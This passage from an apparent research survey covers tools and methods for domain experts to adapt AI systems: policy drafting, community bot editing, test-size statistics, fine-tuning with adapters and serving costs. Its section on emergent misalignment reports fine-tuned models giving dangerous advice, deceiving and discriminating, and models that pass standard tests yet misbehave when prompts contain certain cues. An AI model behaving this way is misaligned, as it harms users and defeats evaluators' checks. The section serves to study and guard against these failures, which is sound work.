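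The trial also doesn't show which feature helped. PolicyPad gave the experts fuller scenarios, quality criteria and a source of suggested rules, and they spent ten more minutes learning to use it. They accepted every rule the second model suggested. One said she accepted even imperfect suggestions because they gave the group ideas. A model may therefore have supplied the wording or content of some of the 40 novel rules. The trial doesn't show whether the experts would have rejected a suggestion that sounded sensible but was wrong. They seldom challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness, and five of the ten mental health experts had already helped to design the tool.

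The clearest gain was that experts could see the effects of their rules. For example, when they noticed the model judging which risks were worth taking, they changed the policy and read the new reply moments later. They worked only with a test model, and Feng and colleagues left it to later research to turn such drafts into policies for a public system.

### Letting a community change its own bot

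Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026), in *Botender*, went further and let people put their changes into effect. Their tool is for Discord, a chat platform where groups run their own spaces, called servers. Many servers use bots to welcome newcomers, answer common questions or warn people who break the rules. Outside developers often build these bots without knowing the group well, and may be gone by the time the group wants a change.

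A Botender bot carries out tasks, each defined in ordinary language by a trigger, which describes when the bot should act, and an action, which describes what it should do. For instance, a research group's server had a task triggered by questions about where the lab is. Its action was to give the room number, explain how to request access and mention the free coffee nearby. When someone posts a message, one model checks it against all the triggers and picks the task that fits best, if any does. Another model then writes the reply.

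To change the bot, a member opens a proposal, which the others can edit and discuss. Before saving an edit, the member must run it on test cases and mark at least one reply as good or bad. Anyone voting to release the change must also have judged at least one reply. Once the proposal has enough votes (three by default), any participant can press a button to apply the change on the server. This is direct adaptation because no developer translates or approves the change.

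Botender generates new test cases for every edit, targeting three common faults in prompts: ambiguous wording, overly narrow wording, and harmful effects on the community. For each fault, one model looks for a suspicious phrase, and another writes a message that should expose the problem. The bot answers the message, and a third model keeps the case only if a reader could see the problem from the message and the reply. A final model selects the five most thought-provoking cases.

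The lawyers' rule could go through the same steps. Suppose its action is "If they have given their jurisdiction, explain the law there; if not, ask for it". A model looking for ambiguity might pick out "their jurisdiction" and write a message from a tenant who has moved to Texas and wants her deposit back from a landlord in Ohio. If the bot explains Texas law, the lawyers will quickly see the ambiguity they missed when they reread the rule. If it explains Ohio law, the third model might discard the case as normal behaviour, and the lawyers would not learn that the phrase was unclear.

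A search for narrow wording might turn up a user who names a city instead of a state, and a search for harmful effects might turn up the woman in hiding, who leaves when the bot asks where she lives. However, Botender's instructions for finding harm come from research on online communities and cover problems such as discouraging newcomers or enforcing rules too harshly. A legal advice service would need different instructions, about missed deadlines or lost rights, and somebody would have to write and test them.

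In an online experiment, 90 people with experience of online groups each read one of nine bot prompts and two sets of five test cases, one generated by Botender and a baseline set from a model simply asked for test cases. Without knowing which was which, most people thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the prompt. Rated individually, Botender's cases averaged 4.1 on this measure, compared with 3.5 for the baseline cases. People also rated Botender's cases as more likely to cause disagreement (3.9 versus 3.2). Several said the baseline cases mostly showed the bot working as intended.

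The experiment somewhat favoured Botender, because the researchers had chosen three prompts to illustrate each of the faults it looks for. The experiment also measured only whether the cases seemed useful. To find out whether they lead to better bots, researchers would have to let people revise their prompts with each set of cases and then test the results on new messages.

### Five days on six servers

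Kuo and colleagues then let groups on six Discord servers use Botender for five days. The servers had between 5 and 429 members and belonged to friends, gamers, a research lab, fans of a band and students who organise programming events. Thirty-one people took part, in groups of three to six. They created 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and released 69 tasks. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, and each group had to release at least three tasks. These conditions explain some of the activity, though most groups did far more than the minimum.

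The test cases influenced participants' edits and decisions. Participants gave a specific case as the reason for 59% of their edits and a general concern for 37%. Botender had generated 95% of the saved cases, and participants had written the rest. One participant realised from the cases that her descriptions of when the bot should speak were not detailed enough. Her group also hesitated to approve its idea for a "gaslighting" bot after seeing replies that dismissed people's feelings. Another group decided from the cases that a task mentioning religion was harmless enough to release.

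Participants gave the test cases an average of 6.3 out of 7 for showing how to improve the bot, and 5.5 for revealing differences of opinion. Thirty of the 31 wanted to keep using Botender. The exception was an administrator who thought they should be able to remove a task without collecting votes.

Botender also failed to warn people when two tasks conflicted, although its bot could carry out only one task per message. It handled each message separately, so it could not follow a conversation, and it stored nothing about members, which ruled out birthday reminders. It could reply to an offensive message but not block it. One participant marked replies as good or bad and expected the bot to learn from this, but the marks only informed other members, and somebody still had to rewrite the instructions.

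The stakes in these groups were low. In one, the bot posted an animated picture of a suspicious glance when someone said something questionable. In another, it answered angry messages in the voice of an old cowboy calming his horse. If the cowboy reply came at the wrong moment, members could laugh or complain, and they all knew who had created the character. By contrast, a tenant who receives the wrong deadline may not find out until she has lost her money.

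The evidence of success also comes mostly from the participants' own opinions. The study did not measure how often the bot replied badly once a task was live. It was also too short for the model to change, for people to forget why they had written a task, or for the novelty to wear off. The 31 participants made changes for servers with 594 members in total, and the other members did not use Botender to design anything. So the study shows that small, willing groups can change a live system without a developer when mistakes do little harm.

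### What an interface has to provide

An interface for direct adaptation needs at least five things. Each corresponds to a problem in these studies or in the earlier attempts to write policies and skills.

| What experts need | What happens without it | PolicyPad | Botender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate trial | They do not learn what their rules do | New replies on request | New replies before an edit is saved |
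| Varied scenarios | A rule works only for the case its author had in mind | A starting set that the group can extend | New awkward cases for every edit |
| Comparison of versions | An edit spoils replies that used to be good | New replies to all scenarios, next to the old ones | New replies to all saved cases |
| A record of reasons | Someone later removes a rule whose purpose nobody remembers | Short summaries of what changed | A description and a linked discussion |
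| A way to undo | A bad change stays in force | Saved versions of the policy | An edit history from which members can restore earlier text |

Experts need varied scenarios even if their rule is clear, because a model may treat accidental features of the examples as part of the rule. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) describes a model that designed small programs from scenarios. In one design for managing courses, the last administrator could leave or change roles only if exactly one guest was registered, because the scenarios happened to contain one guest. After the researchers added scenarios with two guests, the model produced the intended design every time. If all the examples in the lawyers' policy concerned deposits, the chatbot might likewise ask for a location only when a deposit was involved.

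Comparing versions of a policy is hard because a model can give different replies to the same message. Suppose the old policy handles the Ohio tenant correctly 70% of the time and a new one does so 90% of the time. If the lawyers look at one reply from each, they will see the old policy fail and the new one succeed only 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9). In 66% of comparisons, both replies will be right or both will be wrong, and in 7% the better policy will look worse. An interface should therefore generate several replies from each version and show how many were acceptable. PolicyPad and Botender both show a single new reply for each scenario, so an expert could easily reject a good edit or keep a useless one.

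A record of what changed doesn't show why. If the lawyers add that the jurisdiction for a tenancy is where the property is, a later editor may delete this as obvious. She would probably keep it if a note linked the sentence to the Ohio tenant and the reply that went wrong. The saved scenario would then serve partly as a cornerstone case, since it would show why the rule exists and test whether it still works. Botender's linked discussions come closest to this, but only if people write down their reasons there.

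Undoing a change should be quicker than making one. By default, Botender requires three votes to remove a task as well as to add one, which annoyed the administrator. Waiting for two more votes is acceptable when the problem is an unwanted joke on a server for friends, but in a legal chatbot, one lawyer should be able to restore the last approved version immediately and discuss it afterwards. The interface cannot withdraw advice that people have already received, so it should also help the lawyers find the conversations in which the faulty rule applied. If the model has changed in the meantime, restoring the old text will not restore the old behaviour.

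Developers have to build these interfaces and connect them to the live system. Experts can then handle much of the drafting and checking, but they still need to know when they have checked enough.

### How many scenarios are enough?

At the end of a PolicyPad session, one lawyer was pleased to see the model doing everything the group had discussed. But each session started with only five scenarios, and even if a policy passed all five, the lawyers would want to know how often it might still fail with real users.

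Let *p* be the share of conversations in which the chatbot breaks the rule. If the lawyers draw *n* scenarios at random and independently, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 45%, five passes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. With any higher rate, they would be rarer. Statisticians therefore call 45% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

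*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Scenarios, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger tests, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of scenarios. To lower it to one failure in a thousand, the lawyers would need almost 3,000 scenarios without a failure. If one of 200 scenarios fails, the bound rises from 1.5% to about 2.35%.

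The true failure rate may be far below the bound. After five passes it might be 1% or 40%, and five scenarios are too few to show which. They are still very useful for drafting, because a serious fault will often appear in one of them. If a rule fails in half of all conversations, five random scenarios will include at least one failure 97% of the time.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of which drafting tools don't meet. One is that the scenarios resemble the conversations the chatbot will have, in the same proportions. Botender deliberately selects awkward cases, so its results are a poor guide to how often the bot fails in ordinary use. Forty scenarios, each reworded five times, also give the lawyers less information than 200 separate ones, because a policy that handles one version will probably handle the others.

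The scenarios must also be ones the lawyers didn't use to write the policy. If they change a sentence until the Ohio tenant gets a good answer, her case is no longer a fair test of that sentence. It can still catch regressions, but they need new scenarios to estimate the failure rate. They need new ones again each time the policy fails a test and they revise it. The calculation also assumes that somebody judges every reply correctly and that the model stays the same after the test.

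At one minute per reply, a lawyer would need three hours and twenty minutes to judge 200 replies, whereas PolicyPad's groups had 25 minutes to write a set of rules. The teaching consultants described earlier found it tedious to rate whole conversations. A second model could judge most of the replies, but the lawyers would have to check a sample of its judgments, and running the model would cost money.

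Even a large random test can miss rare users who could suffer serious harm. If one user in 200 is hiding from a violent partner, there is a 37% chance that 200 random scenarios will include nobody like her. The chatbot could then fail every such user and still get a perfect score. The lawyers therefore need to deliberately add scenarios about users like her and report those results separately from the random ones.

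A new chatbot has no past conversations to sample at random. The lawyers could use questions clients have sent to their office, with identifying details removed, but people may write differently to a chatbot than to a law firm. A limited release, in which a lawyer reads every reply before the user receives it, would give them their first sample of real conversations.

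## Changing the model itself through examples, corrections and feedback

Suppose the lawyers test their policy on 200 scenarios, and the chatbot still explains the wrong state's law in 20 of them. They have tried several wordings, but each one fixes some replies and makes others worse. A developer might then suggest fine-tuning the model until it asks about the right place without being told to.

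Instructions can fail even when they are clear. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that failed a task, received written advice on what had gone wrong, and tried again with the advice in their prompt. The agents often didn't follow the advice, whether or not it would have helped.

Tacit knowledge, such as a doctor's ability to recognise a type of cell at a glance, is also hard to put into instructions. Many medical systems classify images without taking any text input, so the doctor would have no prompt to edit.

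### What experts can supply without code

Experts can still show what they want, and the four common ways of doing so give a training program different information.

| What the expert supplies | Example from the legal chatbot | What training can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A label | Marks a reply as unacceptable | That such replies should become rarer, but not why |
| A corrected output | Rewrites the reply so that it explains Ohio law | A complete reply to imitate |
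| An edited explanation | Changes the reason from "the user lives in Texas" to "the flat is in Ohio" | Which fact should have decided the case |
| A comparison | Picks the better of two replies | A ranking, but not whether either reply was good |

Corrected outputs are the simplest to use, because developers can train the model on them directly. With comparisons, developers usually first train a reward model, a second model that learns to score replies the way people ranked them. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score higher.

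Edited explanations are the least common form of feedback. They are attractive because a lawyer who corrects the model's explanation of one mistake might prevent many similar ones, but this works only if the explanation is connected to what caused the mistake.

### Correcting a cell classifier

The Rhino-Cyt system lets doctors edit explanations. Rhinocytologists diagnose allergies and inflammation by examining cells scraped from inside the nose. They stain a slide, examine 50 areas of it at 1,000 times magnification, and tally the cells by type, which takes about 15 minutes. Rhino-Cyt uses an image-recognition network to sort the cells into nine types and count them.

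*Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) describes how a doctor would refine the model. She reviews the type the system has given a cell and the system's written explanation. If she disagrees, she selects another type, edits the explanation, or does both. The system records her changes and uses them to retrain the model.

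*A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology*, an earlier paper on the same system by Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues (2024), proposes a way to train the model on the doctor's edits. Separate networks each identify one feature of the cell from the image, such as its colour. A decision tree, which is a series of simple questions about those features, then selects the cell type, and the answers provide the explanation. If the doctor changes the colour in the explanation from red to purple, the cell becomes a new training example for the colour network. If she changes the type, it becomes a new training example for the tree.

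In this design, the explanation describes how the system actually selected the type. Esposito and colleagues also suggest that a language model could write the explanations. That would be riskier, because a doctor could correct the text and the classifier might still make the same mistake.

The interface exists, but model refinement appears to be only a design so far. Esposito and colleagues list techniques that could be used for retraining but don't choose one, and they leave the effect of edited explanations on accuracy to future work. They don't report a model that improved after doctors corrected it.

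Desolda and colleagues tested the interface with nine physicians, who used both the new version and an older one. The researchers had prepared the classifications in advance and included deliberate errors. They found no significant difference between the versions in workload, acceptance or trust, but nine people are too few to rule one out.

The physicians rarely edited the explanations. Experienced physicians could see whether a cell was in the right group and didn't need a written reason. Three participants had trouble telling which cell in a picture an explanation referred to. Two wanted features the system didn't use, such as whether an eosinophil (a cell involved in allergies) had released its granules. As with explicit rules, experts can correct only the features somebody has built in.

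One participant also pointed out that a doctor may know a cell is not the type shown without knowing which type it is. Training should then make the rejected type less likely without changing the others, and the interface would need a category for such cells. A lawyer could similarly know that a reply about a state where they don't practise is wrong without knowing the right answer.

In July 2026, *Explanation-Driven Visual Interventions in Genomics* (Esposito, Buono and Lanzilotti) proposed the same approach for identifying bacteria from genetic samples. It presents an architecture and a prototype screen, but again names only candidate techniques for retraining. So this line of work has not yet shown that editing explanations improves a model.

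When pathologists corrected ripple-down rules, each exception they added could affect only the cases under one rule. Retraining a network, however, can change how it classifies any cell, because the same weights help to classify all of them.

### Teaching a model one person's idea of respect

Judgments about whether someone has behaved respectfully depend more on who is judging than do judgments about cell type, which doctors can often settle by looking more closely. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment to turn one person's idea of a value such as respect into a reward model.

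They tried it on a simple computer game. Four characters each own a quarter of a small grid, where they can pick apples and collect rubbish. The user wants the blue character to act respectfully, and the system finds out what she means as follows:

1. It sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes of the game into groups and shows her a typical one from each group. She says whether the blue character was respectful, and why.
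2. A language model guesses what her judgements depend on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things she might consider, such as whether the character steals apples. She can then revise her answers.
3. The language model judges a new set of episodes using what she has said. It asks her about the episode it is least sure of, adds her answer and repeats this until it is sure enough about the rest.

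A later version of the work, Blair, Larson and Law's *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), defines this uncertainty as 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₀|, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities the model gives to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is only 0.02, and asking about that episode would probably waste the user's time.

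The resulting reward model is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt, so no weights have changed yet. It is meant to stand in for the user during training, when a program may need millions of judgements.

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo spent an average of 16 minutes in the dialogue, then labelled 50 episodes themselves. On 20 of these, the reward model had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective discussion. Balanced accuracy averages the results for respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing would give 50%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Balanced accuracy was 65% with the discussion and 53% without it, but the difference was only borderline significant.

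Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 30 of each person's labels. In the game, these networks reached 59%, less than the dialogue achieved with only four examples. In the car study, they reached 79%, compared with 65% for the dialogue. An expert who has time to label 30 cases may therefore do better with ordinary training, at least when the cases have clear features such as the number of people at risk.

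Pooling everyone's labels worked well for the car (77%) but did no better than chance for the game (48%). The participants used 12 different criteria for respect, and only two participants used the same set.

The dialogue may help partly by changing people's minds. Several participants said the system's suggestions had altered their idea of respect, and they labelled the test episodes after the discussion. According to the 2024 paper, the simpler version had only their statements from before the discussion, so some of its information was out of date.

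A lawyer could use a dialogue like this to work out what she means by a careful answer. The language models in these studies are old, and a current one might understand her better. But a chatbot trained with a reward model that is wrong about a third of the time would learn many wrong things. Blair and colleagues did not use their reward model to train anything.

### Small additions to a large model

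Whatever the experts supply, somebody has to decide how to change the weights. A language model stores them in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can alter every number. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *Zhyper* (2025) describes as well established, leaves the original matrix *W* as it is and trains a small addition. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, the model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

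where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so the two can be added together. (Some versions also multiply *BA* by a scaling number.)

*B* contains *dr* numbers and *A* contains *rk*, for a total of *r*(*d* + *k*). If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, training sets 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or one for every 256 in the original matrix. This limits the changes training can make, because with *r* = 8 every row of *BA* is a mixture of the same eight rows.

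These added matrices make up an adapter, which a developer can store as a separate file and remove to restore the original model. This would give the lawyers a way to undo a bad change. They could also have one adapter for tenancy law and another for employment law, although storing and running many adapters takes extra resources. Developers still choose *r*, the matrices to adapt, and how fast and how long to train.

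### Adapters from a written description

Recent research may remove some of that work. A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network, so it can turn a text into an adapter. *LatentSkill* (2026) lists several examples, including Text-to-LoRA (2025), which makes an adapter from a task description, and Doc-to-LoRA (2026), which makes one from a document. *SHINE* (2026) trains a hypernetwork to make adapters that let a model answer questions about a text that isn't in its input. In *Parametric Skills* (2026), the text is a skill description much like those in the skill files discussed earlier. Once developers have trained the hypernetwork, it produces a new adapter in a single pass, with no further training.

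Wen and colleagues apply this method to feedback. An agent tries a task, and if it fails, a second model writes down what went wrong. The hypernetwork turns these comments, together with the agent's usual instructions, into an adapter, and the agent tries again. Each new adapter replaces the previous one. To train the hypernetwork, the researchers collected successful attempts by agents that had the comments in their prompts. The hypernetwork then learned to make adapters that led the agent to take the same actions without the comments.

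In tests on simulated household tasks and online shopping, the method's success rates were 13.9% and 18.2% higher, respectively, than those of Reflexion, an earlier method that leaves the comments in the prompt. Some of this advantage may come from training the hypernetwork on the same kinds of task, since Reflexion involves no training.

If this worked for the legal chatbot, a lawyer could type "For a tenancy, the jurisdiction is the place where the property is" and have an adapter moments later. She could also keep the sentence, edit it and generate another adapter. But in these tests so far, a model has written the feedback, and the simulation has shown whether each attempt succeeded. A lawyer would have no such signal of whether the adapter had worked.

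Developers would also have to train a hypernetwork for the model the chatbot uses. The hypernetwork would still have to interpret her sentence, and she couldn't read the result.

### Changes far outside the intended topic

Even an adapter that is small compared with the model may have large effects. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. When people asked it about other things, it sometimes told them to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in several fields, and even with adapters in which *r* is 1.

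The most thorough measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained adapters for eight models with public weights on each of 13 datasets known to cause the problem, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

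(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the fine-tuning used up. If a model deceived users in 20% of replies before and 36% after, the result is 0.16 / 0.8, or 0.2.

The average across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. The adapters reached fewer parts of Qwen3.8-27B than of the other models, which may explain why it hardly changed.

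For 12 of the datasets in this study, the researchers also trained adapters on the same questions with good answers, and these adapters caused almost no harmful change. Lawyers who supply careful, correct answers may therefore run a much smaller risk than the GPT-4o experiment suggests.

But the risk is probably not zero. Domingues and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which small amounts of harmless training data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Their training was fairly gentle, with a single pass through the data and a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and a developer who trains for longer might get a worse result. Experts' examples may also contain more mistakes than the experts realise. A file of old tenancy letters could contain a lot of bad advice if the law has changed since, though nobody has shown how much bad advice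 it would take to cause wider harm.

### Why the lawyers would not notice

The lawyers would naturally test a fine-tuned chatbot on tenancy questions. If it passed 200 of them, they could be fairly confident in its answers about tenancy, but they would not know how it responds to a user who asks how to deal with a violent neighbour or a shortage of money. They would have little reason to test such questions, since their examples concerned deposits.

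Good results on the topic may encourage the lawyers to train the model for too long. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the target task before they become misaligned. Once a model has mastered the task, further training barely improves the replies the lawyers are watching, while its replies on other subjects get worse.

A short general test can miss the problem too. Most researchers have used the same eight open-ended questions from the GPT-4o experiment. On average across the eight models, the adapters that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of adapters with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The questions indicate fairly well how much a model has changed overall, but often not what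 has changed.

Researchers also disagree about which models are vulnerable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and more misalignment in larger models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, but they used different data and looked for more kinds of behaviour, which may account for the difference. For now, developers can't assume that a model is safe to fine-tune because it is small.

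### Safeguards that researchers have measured

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, this avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the improvement in task performance. Developers need to save copies of the model during training and test each one, which some companies' fine-tuning services don't allow. Lowering the learning rate doesn't require saved copies, and it removed 76.5% of the misalignment while preserving 97.7% of task performance.

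These methods may work partly because the model learns the examples less thoroughly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found that none clearly gave better general behaviour when the model had learned its examples equally well. If the lawyers need the chatbot to follow their examples very closely, they may have to accept a greater risk of worse behaviour in other situations.

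Developers can also interfere with the model's internal calculations during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of patterns in these calculations that it links to a harmful persona. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random patterns left it at 27.5%. This method requires access to the model's internals and somebody who knows which patterns to block.

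Repairing a model afterwards has been less successful. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned replies from 0% to 40.7%. Two methods of adjusting the model's internal calculations towards honesty as it replied reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. When an adapter causes the damage, removing the adapter is more reliable.

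Some safeguards hide a model's misbehaviour without removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which models with such safeguards passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A model that is safe in a general test might therefore still give harmful answers in conversations that resemble its training data.

An editing tool could run a broad set of tests on other subjects after every round of training, and keep the old model if any behaviour got noticeably worse. The lawyers could then continue supplying examples without thinking of the tests themselves. Developers would still have to choose the tests and decide how much worse a behaviour can get before the new model is rejected.

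## How much computing direct adaptation needs

Running a broad set of tests after every round of training takes computing time, which costs money. Changing a written instruction needs no training, but the model must process that instruction in every conversation. The cheapest method therefore depends on how often experts make changes, how many people use the system, and how many groups want their own version.

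| Route | Wait between an edit and its effect | Cost of each later use | Storage for each group's version | Retesting after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Usually under a second | Almost nothing | A small file | Almost nothing, because a stored case gives the same result every time |
| Instructions in a prompt or skill | Until the next request | The model processes the text each time | A small file | Many new replies, which someone must judge |
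| Policy for a filter | Until the next check | A second model reads every draft | A small file | New decisions on drafts that experts have already judged |
| Adapter | A training run | A small extra calculation for every word | Tens or hundreds of megabytes | Many new replies, plus tests on other subjects |

Explicit rules need little computing. Hospital computers of the 1990s could run the pathologists' rules, and De Sanctis and colleagues' robot software responds in a fraction of a second. The other routes all run a language model, which takes far more computing.

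### Long instructions

A model has to process its whole input before it can write the first word of a reply. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a set of numbers for each one, which it reuses as it writes. A system prompt of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words, therefore delays every reply.

The long prompt also costs money, because companies that host models charge by the token. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens. At that price, the prompt adds two cents to each request.

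Most of this work is the same for every request. With prompt caching, the company stores the results of processing a shared opening and reuses them when another request starts with the same text. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million tokens for this reuse, so the prompt would add about $1 to the cost of the thousand requests. Storing the opening for five minutes costs two and a half cents.

In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured how much caching saved for agents that answered research questions using 10,000-token system prompts. With the best settings for each of four models, caching cut the cost of a session by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first word by 6% to 31%. But GPT-4o took 9% longer to start replying when the cache also held search results that no later session would need.

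The match must be exact from the first token, because the numbers for each token depend on everything before it. If the software puts the time or the user's name at the top of the prompt, the model has to process everything below it again. When the lawyers edit a sentence halfway down, the next request can reuse only the first half. The company then stores the new version, so an edit costs a few cents at most.

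Caching saves less computing when each user has a different version of the prompt. Participants in Arzberger and colleagues' study imagined personal sliders. If each slider added a line at the top of the prompt, users with different settings would no longer share a cached opening. Developers can avoid this by putting personal settings at the end.

Companies also set a minimum length for caching, typically between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. A policy of the length OpenAI recommends is too short to cache by itself, but it adds only about a tenth of a cent to each request.

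### One model with many adapters

Suppose a hundred advice organisations each want to train the legal chatbot on their own examples. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a hundred full copies would need 1,600 gigabytes. According to *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026), an adapter contains a fraction of a percent as many numbers as the model. At half a percent, each adapter would take up 80 megabytes, and a hundred would need 8 gigabytes.

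A server can keep one copy of the base model on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, and process requests from many organisations together. It runs the whole batch through the base weights, then adds the output of each organisation's adapter to the results for that organisation's requests. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that could serve thousands of adapters from a single GPU by keeping them all in ordinary memory and copying only those in use to the GPU.

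Replies slow down when many adapters are active at once. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested batches of 256 requests on a model with 7 billion weights. The model took 35.7 milliseconds to add one token to every reply when the batch used 8 different adapters, and 80.0 milliseconds when it used 128. At those speeds, a 500-token reply would take 40 seconds instead of 18.

Tran and Yu found that even one adapter added 16% to the response time of an 8-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight, and 43% when they compressed the weights to 4 bits. Compression speeds up the base model's calculations but not the adapter's. Their own software runs the two sets of calculations partly at the same time. With it, on different chips, the model was 9% to 14% slower than with no adapter.

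Li, Wang and colleagues save time by switching the adapter off partway through a reply and letting the base model finish. Their system handled up to three times as many requests, while accuracy on tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and science fell by a relative 2.9% on average. The lawyers should find out whether their server does this, because some adapters are needed for the whole reply. An adapter that makes the chatbot ask for a location may be needed for only one sentence, but one that stops it giving deadlines has to stay on until the end.

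The company running the service must also decide which server holds which adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) tested collections of 50, 100 and 200 adapters. Placing them by size and popularity cut the number of GPUs needed by up to half compared with S-LoRA. Experts would never see this work, but their replies would be slower or more expensive without it.

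Someone first has to train the adapter. Tran and Yu needed about 10 to 15 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, to train an adapter for a model with 27 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote many answers to mathematics problems and was rewarded for the correct ones. Training on a few hundred replies corrected by lawyers should be much faster because the model doesn't have to write the answers first, but Tran and Yu did not time that.

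### Running a filter locally

A law firm that doesn't want to send clients' messages to another company for checking could run the filter on its own computer. The smaller model described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, which some consumer graphics cards have. OpenAI says the larger version fits on a single H100. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a smaller classifier that also takes a written policy, checks images and text, and runs on one 16-gigabyte GPU.

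A model that fits in memory may still be too slow. ROOST points out that reasoning classifiers often write hundreds of tokens before each decision. The user has to wait for them, because the chatbot can't show a draft until the filter approves it.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives a rough idea of the delay, although it tested an ordinary language model with three adapters rather than a classifier. An RTX 5070 Ti, a consumer card, generated 442 tokens per second for 8 simultaneous requests and 1,044 for 64. If a filter ran at the same speed and wrote 300 tokens per decision, eight people checking drafts at once would wait about 5 seconds, and 64 people would wait about 18. A small advice office could probably accept the first delay. A busy public service would need more hardware, or a faster classifier that sends only the doubtful drafts to the slower filter.

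### What one retest costs

Suppose the lawyers change a sentence in their policy and want to compare the old and new versions on 200 scenarios. Replies vary, so they ask for five from each version:

200 × 5 × 2 = 2,000 replies.

If each reply needs 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the test uses 8 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it costs

8 × $2 + 1 × $10 = $26.

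If 3,500 of the 4,000 input tokens are a shared opening long enough to cache, the price falls to about $12.70. Anthropic also charges half price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, and this discount would lower the price to about $6.40.

Reading the replies costs much more than the computing. At one minute each, 2,000 replies would take a lawyer 33 hours and 20 minutes. Even at 80 cents an hour, her time would cost more than the $26 of computing. She may also have to repeat the reading. Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, report from early projects that a system typically needs three to five rounds of refinement to meet experts' standards, and that organisations often overlook the continuing cost of experts when they plan.

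A second model could do most of the grading. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If it reads 5,000 tokens and writes 200 for each reply, grading all 2,000 costs about $1.20. The lawyers would then need to know how often the grader is wrong.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, measured this for a system that answers questions from customer service documents. Three people judged 146 answers together, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of several automatic graders. On the company's own examples, the best grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers, but also 38% of the wrong ones. The 38% is uncertain (the 90% interval runs from 19% to 58%) because the test included few wrong answers. A good legal chatbot would present the same problem, since the fewer mistakes it makes,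 the more replies the lawyers have to read before they know whether the grader would detect one.

Adjusting a filter takes less of the lawyers' time than adjusting the chatbot's own prompt. If they change only the filter's policy, they can run it again on the drafts they judged last time, and most of their old verdicts will still apply. If they change the prompt, the chatbot writes new replies, which they have to judge afresh.

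### When the model is replaced

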